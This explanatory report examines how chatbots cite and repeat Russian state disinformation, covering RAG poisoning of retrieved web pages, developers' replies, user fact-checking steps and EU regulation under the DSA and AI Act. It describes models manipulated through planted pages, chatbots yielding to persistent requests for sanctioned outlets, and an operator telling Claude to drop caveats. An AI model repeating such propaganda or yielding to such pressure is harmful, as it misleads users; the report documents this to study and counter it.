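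An honest new local newspaper with few readers may have the same technical profile as a new propaganda site. If the system gives both low scores, chatbots will miss badly needed reporting, and Demos's August plan to revive local news would achieve less.

How a model uses the pages it retrieves probably matters at least as much as how they are ranked. In the August test by NPR and NewsGuard, Huo reports, chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading foreign falsehoods uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Those summaries have the advantage of a mature search engine's ranking, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

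### Sharing information about hostile sites

Exclusion lists, labels and scores depend on someone noticing new sites. A researcher in Paris may find a copy of the Foundation's article while a California company's chatbot continues to cite it for months. If governments, researchers and developers shared domains, server details and samples of text, each could use what the others had found.

Samples of text help identify copied articles. A program can split two articles into overlapping runs of, for example, five words, then divide the number of runs they share by the total number of distinct runs across both. A straight copy scores close to 1, even on a new domain, but a rewrite or translation may score close to 0 although it makes the same claim. Comparing meaning instead of wording would catch many rewrites, but it would also catch fact-checks, which have to describe the story they debunk.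 A filter that automatically removed everything close in meaning to the meat story would therefore remove these fact-checks, which are the best pages about it.

There are enough cases to justify some cooperation. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes research that identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a part, including attempts to corrupt the sources used to train models. Companies could cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Three of the five companies in Demos's test were founders. The other two, xAI and Mistral, were not, and a system that left them out would miss the company behind one of the answers that most plainly endorsed the Foundation.

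On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile states' information attacks. Two months later its remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but says the government should also make better use of what it already has. If the centre shares data with AI companies, it will matter whether they get evidence they can assess or a list they feel obliged to follow, because a mistake on a shared list could remove an innocent site from every major chatbot at once.

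### The argument over removal

flyingpenguin thinks that the July report is an attempt to "push state censorship", largely because Will Perrin funded it. The blog says that he managed the 2001 white paper that created Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and later chaired the coalition that lobbied for the Online Safety Act. It isn't surprising that someone who believes in regulating platforms would pay for research that favours regulating chatbots, and it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

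The censorship worry deserves more attention than the blog's attack on Perrin. A government that can tell chatbots to ignore one site could do the same with others, and users would rarely notice, because an answer does not show which pages the system left out. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* compares how often models refuse to write flyers and poems critical of governments in different jurisdictions. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warns that products built on these models could inadvertently pass on some governments' restrictions on speech. Filtering sources is milder than refusing to write, but a developer that applied every government's list worldwide would create much the same problem.

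Private lists can also go wrong. GDI has for years compiled an exclusion list for advertisers, and in 2024 the British opinion site UnHerd complained publicly after learning it had been included, apparently because of its articles about gender. UnHerd is not a Russian influence operation. GDI's October test covered a much narrower category, sites it attributes to hostile states. Any list for chatbots would need to stay that narrow and give sites a way to appeal.

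ISD, whose researchers found DeepSeek citing the Foundation in 2025, prefers adding context over relying on removal alone. GDI takes a similar position, though it is testing exclusion lists. It says citing a sanctioned or state-directed site "need not be problematic" if the chatbot names the source clearly, puts the claim in context and debunks it where appropriate. A citation also lets readers investigate for themselves. If no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim, GDI wants the chatbot to say so.

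Claude's answer about Volnoye is a good argument for this view. Claude could tell the user that all the reports came from Russian state media because it had read them. With those sites excluded, it could have said at most that it had found no evidence, which is true but less helpful to someone who has just seen the story on social media. The argument is weaker for Mistral, because it gave no warning in about four fifths of the answers that repeated a claim.

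Demos bases its case for stronger duties on that unreliability. Developers have had public warnings about Russian sources since at least 2024, yet in July 2026 all five models still cited the Foundation favourably. Lawmakers could require a company to measure how often its chatbot endorses material from hostile operations and to reduce that rate, without requiring it to remove sources. The company could choose between filters, labels and better training. This would partly answer the censorship objection, because no official would decide which pages a chatbot could read, but a company that fears a fine may still find it easiest to exclude anything doubtful.

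It probably makes sense to exclude the Foundation's own site for some questions and allow it for others. A chatbot has no good reason to use the site as a source on Ukraine's power cuts, so users lose nothing if developers exclude it from those answers. If a user asks about the Foundation, or about a story that started there, the model needs access to information about where the story came from. Outside the EU, and probably inside it while the Foundation faces only an asset freeze, a developer can let the model read the page and require it to identify the publisher. This would be harder with the copies, because the system would first have to detect them.

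## July to September 2026: how the chatbot developers responded

When Euronews asked the five developers about Demos's results, only Mistral and OpenAI answered on the record. Nilsson-Julien quotes an unnamed "source familiar with" Anthropic, so the source's arguments below are not the company's official position. xAI and Google had not replied when the article appeared. Nobody she quotes denies that the models gave these answers.

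Mistral's spokesperson said the company takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps investing in ways to detect and prevent it. Mistral also said that Demos had tested a "raw" model, not its finished product, Vibe Work. OpenAI said that it had retired the tested model, which had been available only through the API, and that it has teams working to disrupt covert influence operations. The source familiar with Anthropic said that the company has enforcement systems against misinformation and a similar threat intelligence team, and that its model is built to present a wide range of perspectives.

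The Observer also covered the report, and InternetUA's summary of its article includes replies from Mistral and OpenAI but none from the other three companies. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have commented on the Demos findings since. Google had not commented on ISD's study in October 2025 either, according to Firstpost's *Is Russia feeding ChatGPT, Gemini chatbots on Ukraine war?* (2025).

### The API and the finished product

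A business that uses an API sends text to the model and gets text back. It writes the model's standing instructions, decides whether the model can search, and can often choose which sites to block. In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes those choices itself. Demos's results therefore don't show how often ChatGPT endorses the Foundation's stories, and OpenAI is right to object if anyone reads them that way. (OpenAI did put GPT 4.1 Mini into ChatGPT in May 2025, so its "API only" description can be accurate only for a later period.)

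GPT 4.1 Mini was fast and cheap, which suited the many small companies that build chatbots on another company's model. Their customers often don't know whose model they are using. According to InternetUA, Miller is particularly worried about AI companion apps, where people talk to a virtual character over long periods. Such an app may have only a handful of developers, none of whom have heard of the Foundation, while OpenAI has specialists in Russian influence operations. If OpenAI leaves its API customers to screen sources, the job falls to the people least able to do it. OpenAI could instead block known hostile sites by default when a model searches through the API, and let customers who study propaganda turn the filter off.

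Mistral has a slightly better case. Mistral Small 3.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It can't search the web unless whoever runs it connects it to a search engine. If Demos made that connection, Mistral did not choose the pages the model read. But Mistral trained the model that endorsed the Foundation's story about Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining, and it can't recall copies already downloaded.

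Mistral told Euronews that Vibe Work has built-in reasoning and "context scanning". It is unclear what the scanning looks for. If it looks only for hidden commands to the model in web pages, it would miss a false article that contains none.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested finished chatbots over the summer, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok agreed to reproduce material from RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe (formerly Le Chat) resisted at first but complied when RSF kept asking. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them.

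RSF deliberately asked for banned material, so these results don't show what happens when somebody asks an innocent question. ISD's neutral questions are closer to ordinary use, and some of the answers still cited Russian state sources. ISD also used the consumer chatbots, so the API argument doesn't apply to its study.

### Retiring the model

Switching off GPT 4.1 Mini stops it from producing more answers that endorse the meat story. OpenAI's newer models might still produce such answers, depending partly on why GPT 4.1 Mini did.

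If GPT 4.1 Mini found the story by searching the web, its successors may find the same pages. Miller writes that RAG poisoning works "on the live web, right now, without touching the model at all". If GPT 4.1 Mini learned the story in training, retiring it removes one set of weights, but developers train new models on newer copies of the web, which may contain more of the Foundation's articles.

A newer model could still do better with the same pages. In an interview with CloudTweaks (2026), a member of one research team described testing 17 GEO techniques, and five combinations of them, on five models. Four of the models were susceptible to at least one technique. The team kept the retrieval process and the pages the same and changed only the model, so the differences had to come from how each model handled the pages.

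Replacing a model can reduce harmful answers even if search still returns the Foundation's pages, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that search returns a Foundation page for 60% of questions about its stories, and the old model endorses the story in 30% of those cases. Ignoring anything the model learned in training, it gives a harmful answer to 18% of the questions. If a new model endorses the story in only 10% of those cases, the rate falls to 6% with no change to the search. But if the Foundation later gets its pages into 90% of the searches, the rate rises to 9%.

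OpenAI could support the retirement argument by testing the model that replaced GPT 4.1 Mini on Demos's questions, with search switched on, and publishing the answers. It does not appear to have done so. GDI reported high rates for newer models from Anthropic and Mistral, so the replacement would not necessarily pass.

OpenAI made a different argument in October 2025. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told WIRED that the company tries to stop people from using ChatGPT to spread false information, including content linked to state-backed actors. According to Firstpost, OpenAI also said that ISD's findings were about its search rather than its core model. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* reports that the company attributed part of the problem to internet search results rather than direct manipulation of the model.

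OpenAI was probably right about the cause, since data voids explain a lot of these citations. But ChatGPT's search is also OpenAI's product. The company decides how results reach the model, publishes the answer under its own brand, and can change search without retraining the model. And if search results were the problem in 2025, retiring a model in 2026 doesn't fix them. The two replies concern different products, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the earlier one makes the later one look less adequate.

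OpenAI came closer to addressing search in its reply to The Observer. It said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of open sources, cites them transparently and filters harmful content. "Harmful content" may or may not include a sanctioned organisation's articles. Transparent citation is useful, but when GPT 4.1 Mini cited the Foundation, the citation probably made the meat story more convincing.

A citation also doesn't show why the system picked that page over others. In a July 2026 study summarised by EU DisinfoLab, the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 news queries to five AI systems in Germany, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre criticised the lack of transparency in how the systems select their sources.

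### Many perspectives on an invented story

The person familiar with Anthropic said its model presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have a particular viewpoint or agenda. This policy is sensible for many questions about the war. For example, people disagree about whether Ukraine should give up territory for peace, and a chatbot that gave only one view would serve its users badly.

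The Foundation's claim that Ukraine sells its dead soldiers as meat is invented, and an answer that presents it alongside Ukraine's denial makes it look like one side of a real dispute. Demos counted such answers as serving the Foundation, so a model could follow this policy faithfully and still fail the test.

A more charitable reading is that the model should identify when a source has an agenda and search for other sources. This would work well for the mining story, but for the meat story the model may find only the original and copies of it.

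Propagandists can also fake a range of sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators who used Claude to do this, passing claims through chains of outlets so that they seemed independently confirmed. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. A model that reads the resulting articles may mistake one perspective for several. It would do better to check how many of the articles rest on separate evidence, which is roughly what Claude did with the Volnoye story in GDI's test.

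### Banning accounts and screening pages

OpenAI and the source familiar with Anthropic both mentioned the companies' teams that counter influence operations. These teams look for people who misuse a model to produce propaganda. The reports that the two companies published in August and September show that this work does little to stop models from reading and repeating propaganda.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, is about the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote prompts in Russian, asked for social media posts mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs of where they came from. The posts promoted the institute's website, which ranked countries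 on a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia.

The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published many articles that looked like research. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere and sometimes credited the wrong author, as with an article on migration attributed to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI also found a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Slavic word for a traffic light.

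Like the Foundation, the institute presented itself as a respectable organisation, and a retrieval system might wrongly treat its site as a good source. But OpenAI says that its models did not generate the articles on the site. Banning the accounts stopped ChatGPT from writing posts for these users but did not take down the website. OpenAI does not say in the report whether it also excluded the site from ChatGPT's search.

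Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. Anthropic often sees an operation while somebody is still planning it and writing its material, earlier than a social media company would. When its investigators identify an operation, they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve detection. They cannot see what happens to the content once the operation is live, which is when a chatbot could start retrieving it, so they depend on outside research to find out.

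In one case, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, designed to improve the sites' authority in search rankings. Removing the account stopped the network from using it to produce more articles, but did not take down the thousands already online, which any company's chatbot might find.

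Anthropic rated this operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because it found no sign that the content had spread beyond the network. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. The scale is useful for comparing operations aimed at people, but it may understate the risk of chatbots retrieving the content. An article that almost no one has read can still fill a data void, where a chatbot may well use it.

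A propagandist can also avoid account bans by running an open-weight model privately or by writing articles without AI. The five companies' models can cite the Foundation even if it has no account with any of them. *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025) argues that models such as ChatGPT and Claude are poorly suited to sustained covert operations because the companies that host them can detect the misuse and shut it down, though Anthropic's nine cases show that people still try.

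The investigations could still help with screening. They can show a company who is writing for a website, which outside researchers may take months to establish. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which revealed more about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. If OpenAI's investigators passed the addresses of websites used in such campaigns to its search team, investigations that now end in banned accounts could also protect users who ask questions.

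### Published rules on sources

In their replies to Euronews, as Nilsson-Julien reports them, none of the companies mentions a specific rule on sanctioned sources. A company may still have such a rule and keep it private, if only to stop propagandists from testing their sites against it.

Some published rules come close to covering sources like the Foundation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to treat instructions in web pages as information, not commands. This protects against a page with a hidden order to, say, recommend a product, but the Foundation's article on cryptocurrency mining can influence an answer without one if the model accepts its claims. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more relevant. It asks for appropriate scepticism towards content from low-quality or unreliable websites, though the model still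 has to recognise that a supposed human rights group is unreliable.

Google has said that its anti-spam policies apply to the AI features in its search engine. Those policies mainly cover cheating the rankings, so a site could follow them and still publish lies. They also may not cover Gemini 2.5 Flash when another company uses it through the API. xAI has published some of Grok's standing instructions, and a version from July 2025 told it to find sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. That assumption would apply to newspapers as well as the Foundation. Mistral cited no published rule in its reply to Euronews.

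Chatbots' behaviour is some evidence of rules that companies haven't published. Meta AI was the only chatbot that refused RSF's requests for RT and Sputnik material, and RSF concluded that compliance with the sanctions is technically possible. Gemini and Vibe resisted at first, which suggests that they have some safeguard too, though evidently one that a persistent user can get past. A request for RT is fairly easy to recognise because the user names the outlet. But someone who asks whether Zelensky's mining caused the power cuts doesn't mention the Foundation, so a safeguard that depends on the wording of the request would miss the question.

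## August 2026: advice to users on recognising Kremlin narratives

While the developers' safeguards have these gaps, users have to check doubtful answers themselves. Nilsson-Julien's article on the Demos findings described the failures and the companies' replies, but neither it nor InternetUA's coverage explained how to test an answer. Articles about other tests gave more practical guidance. Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, had already asked how users could protect themselves from chatbots misled by pro-Russian sites. In August 2026 the American public radio network NPR put a similar question to Mike Caulfield, a researcher who teaches people to judge online information.

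### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR and NewsGuard had just tested popular chatbots with 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Huo reported for NPR that the chatbots debunked the claims about 75% of the time on average.

That is better than the 52% in Demos's test, but the two tests used different stories and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A chatbot can fail to debunk a claim by refusing to discuss it, which is unhelpful but doesn't tell the user anything false. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a separate NewsGuard audit from the same month, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. If NPR also counted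 refusals as failures, fewer than a quarter of its answers would have misled anyone.

The weaker performance of the AI summaries above search results complicates any advice to users, because many people who see a summary were looking for a list of links and may not think of it as a chatbot's answer.

Caulfield advised users to ask the chatbot to check its evidence. This follow-up can make the chatbot search again or compare pages it had only summarised.

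### What each check catches

Most advice about doubtful answers amounts to five checks, several of which are older than chatbots. In Caulfield's SIFT method, which he developed for reading websites, people stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace a claim to its original context.

| Check | Failure it catches | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a loaded question | The chatbot went along with a claim because the question assumed it | The claim is also in the pages it retrieves, so it comes back |
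| Open the cited page | The page is missing, or does not support the sentence beside it | The page does contain the claim, and the claim is false |
| Find out who runs the site | The chatbot treated a propaganda outlet as a charity or newspaper | The site is an unfamiliar one carrying a copy |
| Look for independent reporting | The chatbot relied on one source, or on several that repeat it | Copies look like separate reports |
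| Ask the chatbot for its evidence | The chatbot stopped at the first pages it found | The second answer rests on the same pages |

An organisation that invents stories can also invent a respectable history for itself, so a site's own "About" page may not reveal who runs it. In 2017 Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University published a study of how historians, students and professional fact-checkers judged unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers quickly left the site and looked up what others had written about it, while many of the historians and students stayed on the page and trusted its logo or official-sounding name.

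### Checking the story about cryptocurrency mining

A user might ask how cryptocurrency mining by President Zelensky's circle has caused Ukraine's power cuts, and get an answer like the one Mistral Small 3.2 gave Demos. Nilsson-Julien quotes that answer as connecting "the critical state of Ukraine's energy system" with the activities of senior officials close to Zelensky. The answer cited the Foundation's supposed investigation.

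The question assumes that the mining happens and causes the power cuts. The user could instead ask whether there is any evidence of such mining and, separately, what has caused the power cuts. The second question should bring up reports of Russian attacks on power stations. If the chatbot blames mining in reply to the original question but Russian attacks in reply to the new one, the original wording probably affected its answer. One comparison can't prove this, since chatbots can also give different answers to an identical question.

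Separating the two claims also makes them easier to check. According to InternetUA, the false claim is that high officials are involved in a large cryptocurrency mining network at state power stations. Miller described a broader version to Euronews, in which the mining is why Ukraine is running out of power. Proof that an official had mined cryptocurrency at a power station would not show that mining caused a national shortage.

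Next, the user opens the cited page. It probably makes the claim, since Demos took its test questions from the Foundation's articles. A user who stopped here would trust the false story more, because the citation is accurate and the article looks thoroughly researched.

Looking up the publisher works much better. Searching for the Foundation's name with the word "sanctions" takes about a minute and should lead to the EU's description of it as a fake human rights organisation. By Demos's count, 30.9% of the models' answers left this context out. The search removes the only reason the answer gave for believing the mining story, though it doesn't prove the story false.

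Independent reporting is harder to judge in this case because a real scandal resembles the invented one. In November 2025, Ukraine's anti-corruption investigators accused a former business partner of Zelensky of organising a kickback scheme at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. A user who searches for corruption, energy and Zelensky's circle will find plenty of good reporting on that case, and might take it as confirmation of the invented one. But the Energoatom case concerned bribes from contractors and had nothing to do with mining. The user needs a report that supports the specific claim with evidence that didn't come from the Foundation.

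The Energoatom case also shows that a story's theme is a poor guide to whether it is propaganda. Corruption among Ukrainian officials is a common Kremlin theme, and a reader who dismissed every story about it would have dismissed this one too. A common theme is a good reason to check a story, but not to dismiss it without checking.

If the search turns up only the Foundation and sites repeating it, the user has probably found a data void, the explanation favoured in the Manchester and Bern paper *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Real scoops also begin with one outlet, so a lack of other coverage doesn't prove a claim false. But Ukrainian journalists covered the Energoatom case closely and would have had good reason to pursue a mining operation large enough to black out the country.

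Finally, the user can follow Caulfield's advice and ask which of the chatbot's sources are independent of the Foundation, and what evidence there is against the claim. This is better than asking "Are you sure?", because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user merely sounds doubtful. A good reply would state that the whole story originated with one sanctioned organisation. If the chatbot offers new links instead, the user has to check those too.

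### How well chatbots correct themselves

Asking a chatbot for its evidence works only if the chatbot can find something better the second time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been running a trial in which it asks chatbots about false claims circulating online. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly accepted as real an AI-generated picture of a cabin window, supposedly from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. Other models accepted AI-generated political banners or a fake council poster as genuine, or said that unrelated footage came from Iran or Israel.

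Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving incorrect information. The corrections are encouraging, but they depended at least partly on fact-checking by others. Caulfield's advice is therefore probably least useful in the first hours of a false story, when many people are seeing it for the first time.

The same limit applies to the mining story in a language with few fact-checks. A user could get around it by asking the question again in English, or in another language with more reporting on Ukraine, and comparing the answers. This takes little effort, but the user has to read a second language and remember to try it.

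### Whether a different chatbot would help

In early 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language (EKI) tested how well language models resist Kremlin narratives about Estonia, as part of a comparison of how well they cope with Estonian. Specialists from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, helped choose the narratives. According to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian account of the results published in June, the most expensive commercial models were the most resistant, and Anthropic's were among the best. Older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini scored lower, as did the open models Mistral and Meta's Llama.

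The differences appeared mainly when the questions were slanted. Models that seemed reliable when asked neutral questions could produce misleading statements when a user asked loaded questions or deliberately looked for biased material. In some cases, such prompts nearly doubled the chance that an answer would repeat Kremlin rhetoric. ISD had found a similar effect on the sources that chatbots cite, so rewording a loaded question can improve both the answer and its sources.

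EKI tested the models in Estonian, English and Russian. The best models gave much the same answers in all three languages, while results for the weaker ones varied by as much as 15%. The cheaper and open models did considerably worse in Russian, so the choice of model matters more for a Russian speaker in Estonia or Latvia than for someone who asks in English.

There are problems with advising people, based on these results, to use the most expensive chatbot available. Many institutions can only use open models, as EKI's Krister Kruusma pointed out, so someone using a public body's chatbot may be unable to choose the model or find out which one it is. Paying more also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 presented some contested or false claims as true, even though it comes from one of the companies that did best in Estonia.

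Rankings of chatbots also differ between tests. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) describes a test in which Latvian journalists gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude four questions containing Kremlin messages, in Latvian and Russian. Grok used Kremlin propaganda sources most often and Gemini was the most neutral. In EKI's test, Gemini's results were inconsistent, even though it did well on other tasks in Estonian. The two findings are compatible, because Re:Baltica examined sources and EKI examined what the answers said, and Google may have changed its models between the tests. Four questions are also too few for a firm ranking. A user could reasonably avoid old and very small models on this evidence, but a high ranking is not a good reason to stop checking a chatbot's answers.

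### Where the advice runs out

When an answer gives no source, the user cannot check the page or its publisher. Asking for a source afterwards helps less than it seems to, because the model may find a page that supports what it learned in training, or invent a link. Searching for independent reporting on the claim still works, because the user doesn't need to know the original source.

If a chatbot cites a copy of the Foundation's article on a site with a newspaper-like name, a search for the site's owner may find nothing. Searching for an unusual sentence from the article in quotation marks may turn up earlier versions, unless someone has translated or rewritten the text. Columns like those of Lucas Leiroz are easier to trace because they link to the Foundation, but the user has to open the column to see the link.

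All five checks take several minutes, and most people use a chatbot to save time, so they are unlikely to check every answer this way. It is more realistic to keep the checks for answers that make a serious accusation or rely on an unfamiliar organisation, and the mining story does both.

But an answer can be wrong without either of those signs. In March 2026, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the Armenian outlet CivilNet debunked the videos. CivilNet's journalists later asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, in three languages, whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) report in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* that 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes. Answering in Russian,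 Claude gave Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, as the most telling example, but Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism by him.

The fake videos may not have caused all 11 answers. A chatbot could have named Tankian simply because he is a famous Armenian-American artist and so a likely critic of a controversial prime minister. Either way, the question was reasonable, and few users would have thought to ask for evidence of something as plausible as a rock singer criticising a politician.

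## Autumn 2026: calls to regulate chatbots and the platform law already in force

Even careful users will miss plausible errors like that one, which is a good argument for making developers responsible for them. On 2 September 2026 Reporters Without Borders (RSF), the press freedom organisation that had tested chatbots over the summer, asked the European Union to act. Three weeks later Euronews' Russian edition published an interview with the head of RSF's technology desk, under a headline describing chatbots as a channel for Russian propaganda that needs regulating like media platforms.

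RSF had found that every chatbot it tested except Meta AI would reproduce articles from outlets under EU sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok sometimes did so after coming across web pages that mentioned the sanctions. This is probably the most damaging detail for the developers, because the chatbots already had the information needed to warn users. A developer could have fixed that part of the problem without compiling a list of bad sites.

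RSF made two formal demands of Brussels, according to the AFP report in Blick, *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026). It wants an investigation into how far OpenAI is failing in its obligation to prevent systemic disinformation risks on ChatGPT, and infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. In the later interview, RSF also called for the EU to classify conversational AI as high-risk. RSF's *L'IA et droit à l'information* (2024) had already recommended a liability regime for AI developers.

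OpenAI promised to look at the evidence more closely. The European Commission does not appear to have answered RSF in public.

All these demands face legal difficulties. The obligation RSF accuses OpenAI of breaching does not apply until January 2027. RSF did not specify which duty the other companies had broken. "Infringement proceedings" usually means a case the Commission brings against a member state. EU law has no category called "media platform" that would obviously include a chatbot. RSF also tested banned outlets, and the Foundation is not one of them. But the EU had just put ChatGPT under much stricter supervision, as a search engine.

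### When a chatbot is a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services that carry other people's information. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, two days before RSF published its findings, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

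The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to questions partly by searching the web. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search for the six months to September 2025 and later reported 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for a very large search engine.

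The word "intermediary" is the weak point in this classification, because an intermediary normally passes on other people's information and ChatGPT writes its own answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation six months earlier, suggests that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. That seems strained, since storing users' words doesn't mean that someone else wrote the answers. The paper's argument from the phrase "in any format" is better. OpenAI could ask a court to annul the designation, but Amazon and Zalando challenged theirs and lost in the EU's General Court in 2025. OpenAI would also have to explain why its own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

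The decision does not automatically extend to other chatbots. Before it was made, a Commission spokesman said officials would judge them "case-by-case", according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon says it thinks any assistant that searches the live web should prepare for designation. Claude or Mistral's Vibe would need both a search function and 45 million monthly EU users to face the same duties.

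A chatbot is less likely to count as an online platform than as a search engine. Under the DSA, an online platform stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and a private chatbot answer does neither in the ordinary sense. Grok is a partial exception because it posts public replies on X, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. Google's AI Overviews appear in Google Search, which is a designated search engine. RSF's references to media platforms may therefore be politically effective, but the search engine rules give regulators a stronger legal basis for acting.

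### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

OpenAI will have to identify and assess the systemic risks that come from ChatGPT's design, functioning or use, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Article 34 of the DSA lists the kinds of risk, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse and public security.

Illegal content is the obvious category for RT, because the EU's broadcasting ban covers its material. It fits the Foundation less well, since an asset freeze does not make the Foundation's articles illegal. The Commission would probably have to rely on harm to civic discourse or public security instead. Article 34 supports this approach because it requires the risk assessment to consider deliberate manipulation of the service, which describes RAG poisoning fairly well. The assessment must also account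 for language differences, so OpenAI could not rely on good results in English if ChatGPT did much worse in Russian.

It is harder to say when a few bad answers become a systemic risk. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users asks ten questions a month, and one answer in 600,000 spreads one of the Foundation's stories. These rates are invented, but at them ChatGPT would give about 2,650 such answers a month. OpenAI could call that a negligible share of 1.6 billion answers. A regulator could reply that they are likely to go to people who have just seen the story on social media, perhaps in the week before an election.

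The DSA leaves the choice of remedy largely to the company, but OpenAI would have to show that its remedy worked. GDI's trial suggests that an exclusion list may not change the conclusions in a chatbot's answers, so a company that added a list without measuring those answers again would have a weak case.

It is unclear whether these duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the decision does not seem to separate search from chat, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess in any case. The case for covering the API is weaker. Demos used GPT 4.1 Mini as a bare model, and OpenAI could fairly argue that the designation of ChatGPT does not extend to every app other companies build on its models.

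The designation may do most good by giving researchers access to ChatGPT's data. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks and check whether the company's measures work. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, already uses this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could show how often ordinary users get answers based on the Foundation's pages. Unvetted researchers can still use data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

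The Commission will supervise ChatGPT with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But an investigation usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, so one that began in January 2027 might not finish until mid-2028 or later.

### The AI Act and manipulation

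The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as products, so it could in principle cover the API answers that the DSA does not. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy, but these duties do not require the models' answers to be true.

The duties that bear on manipulation apply only to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, explains how to comply. All five developers whose models Demos tested signed its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed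 the whole code, while xAI signed only that chapter.

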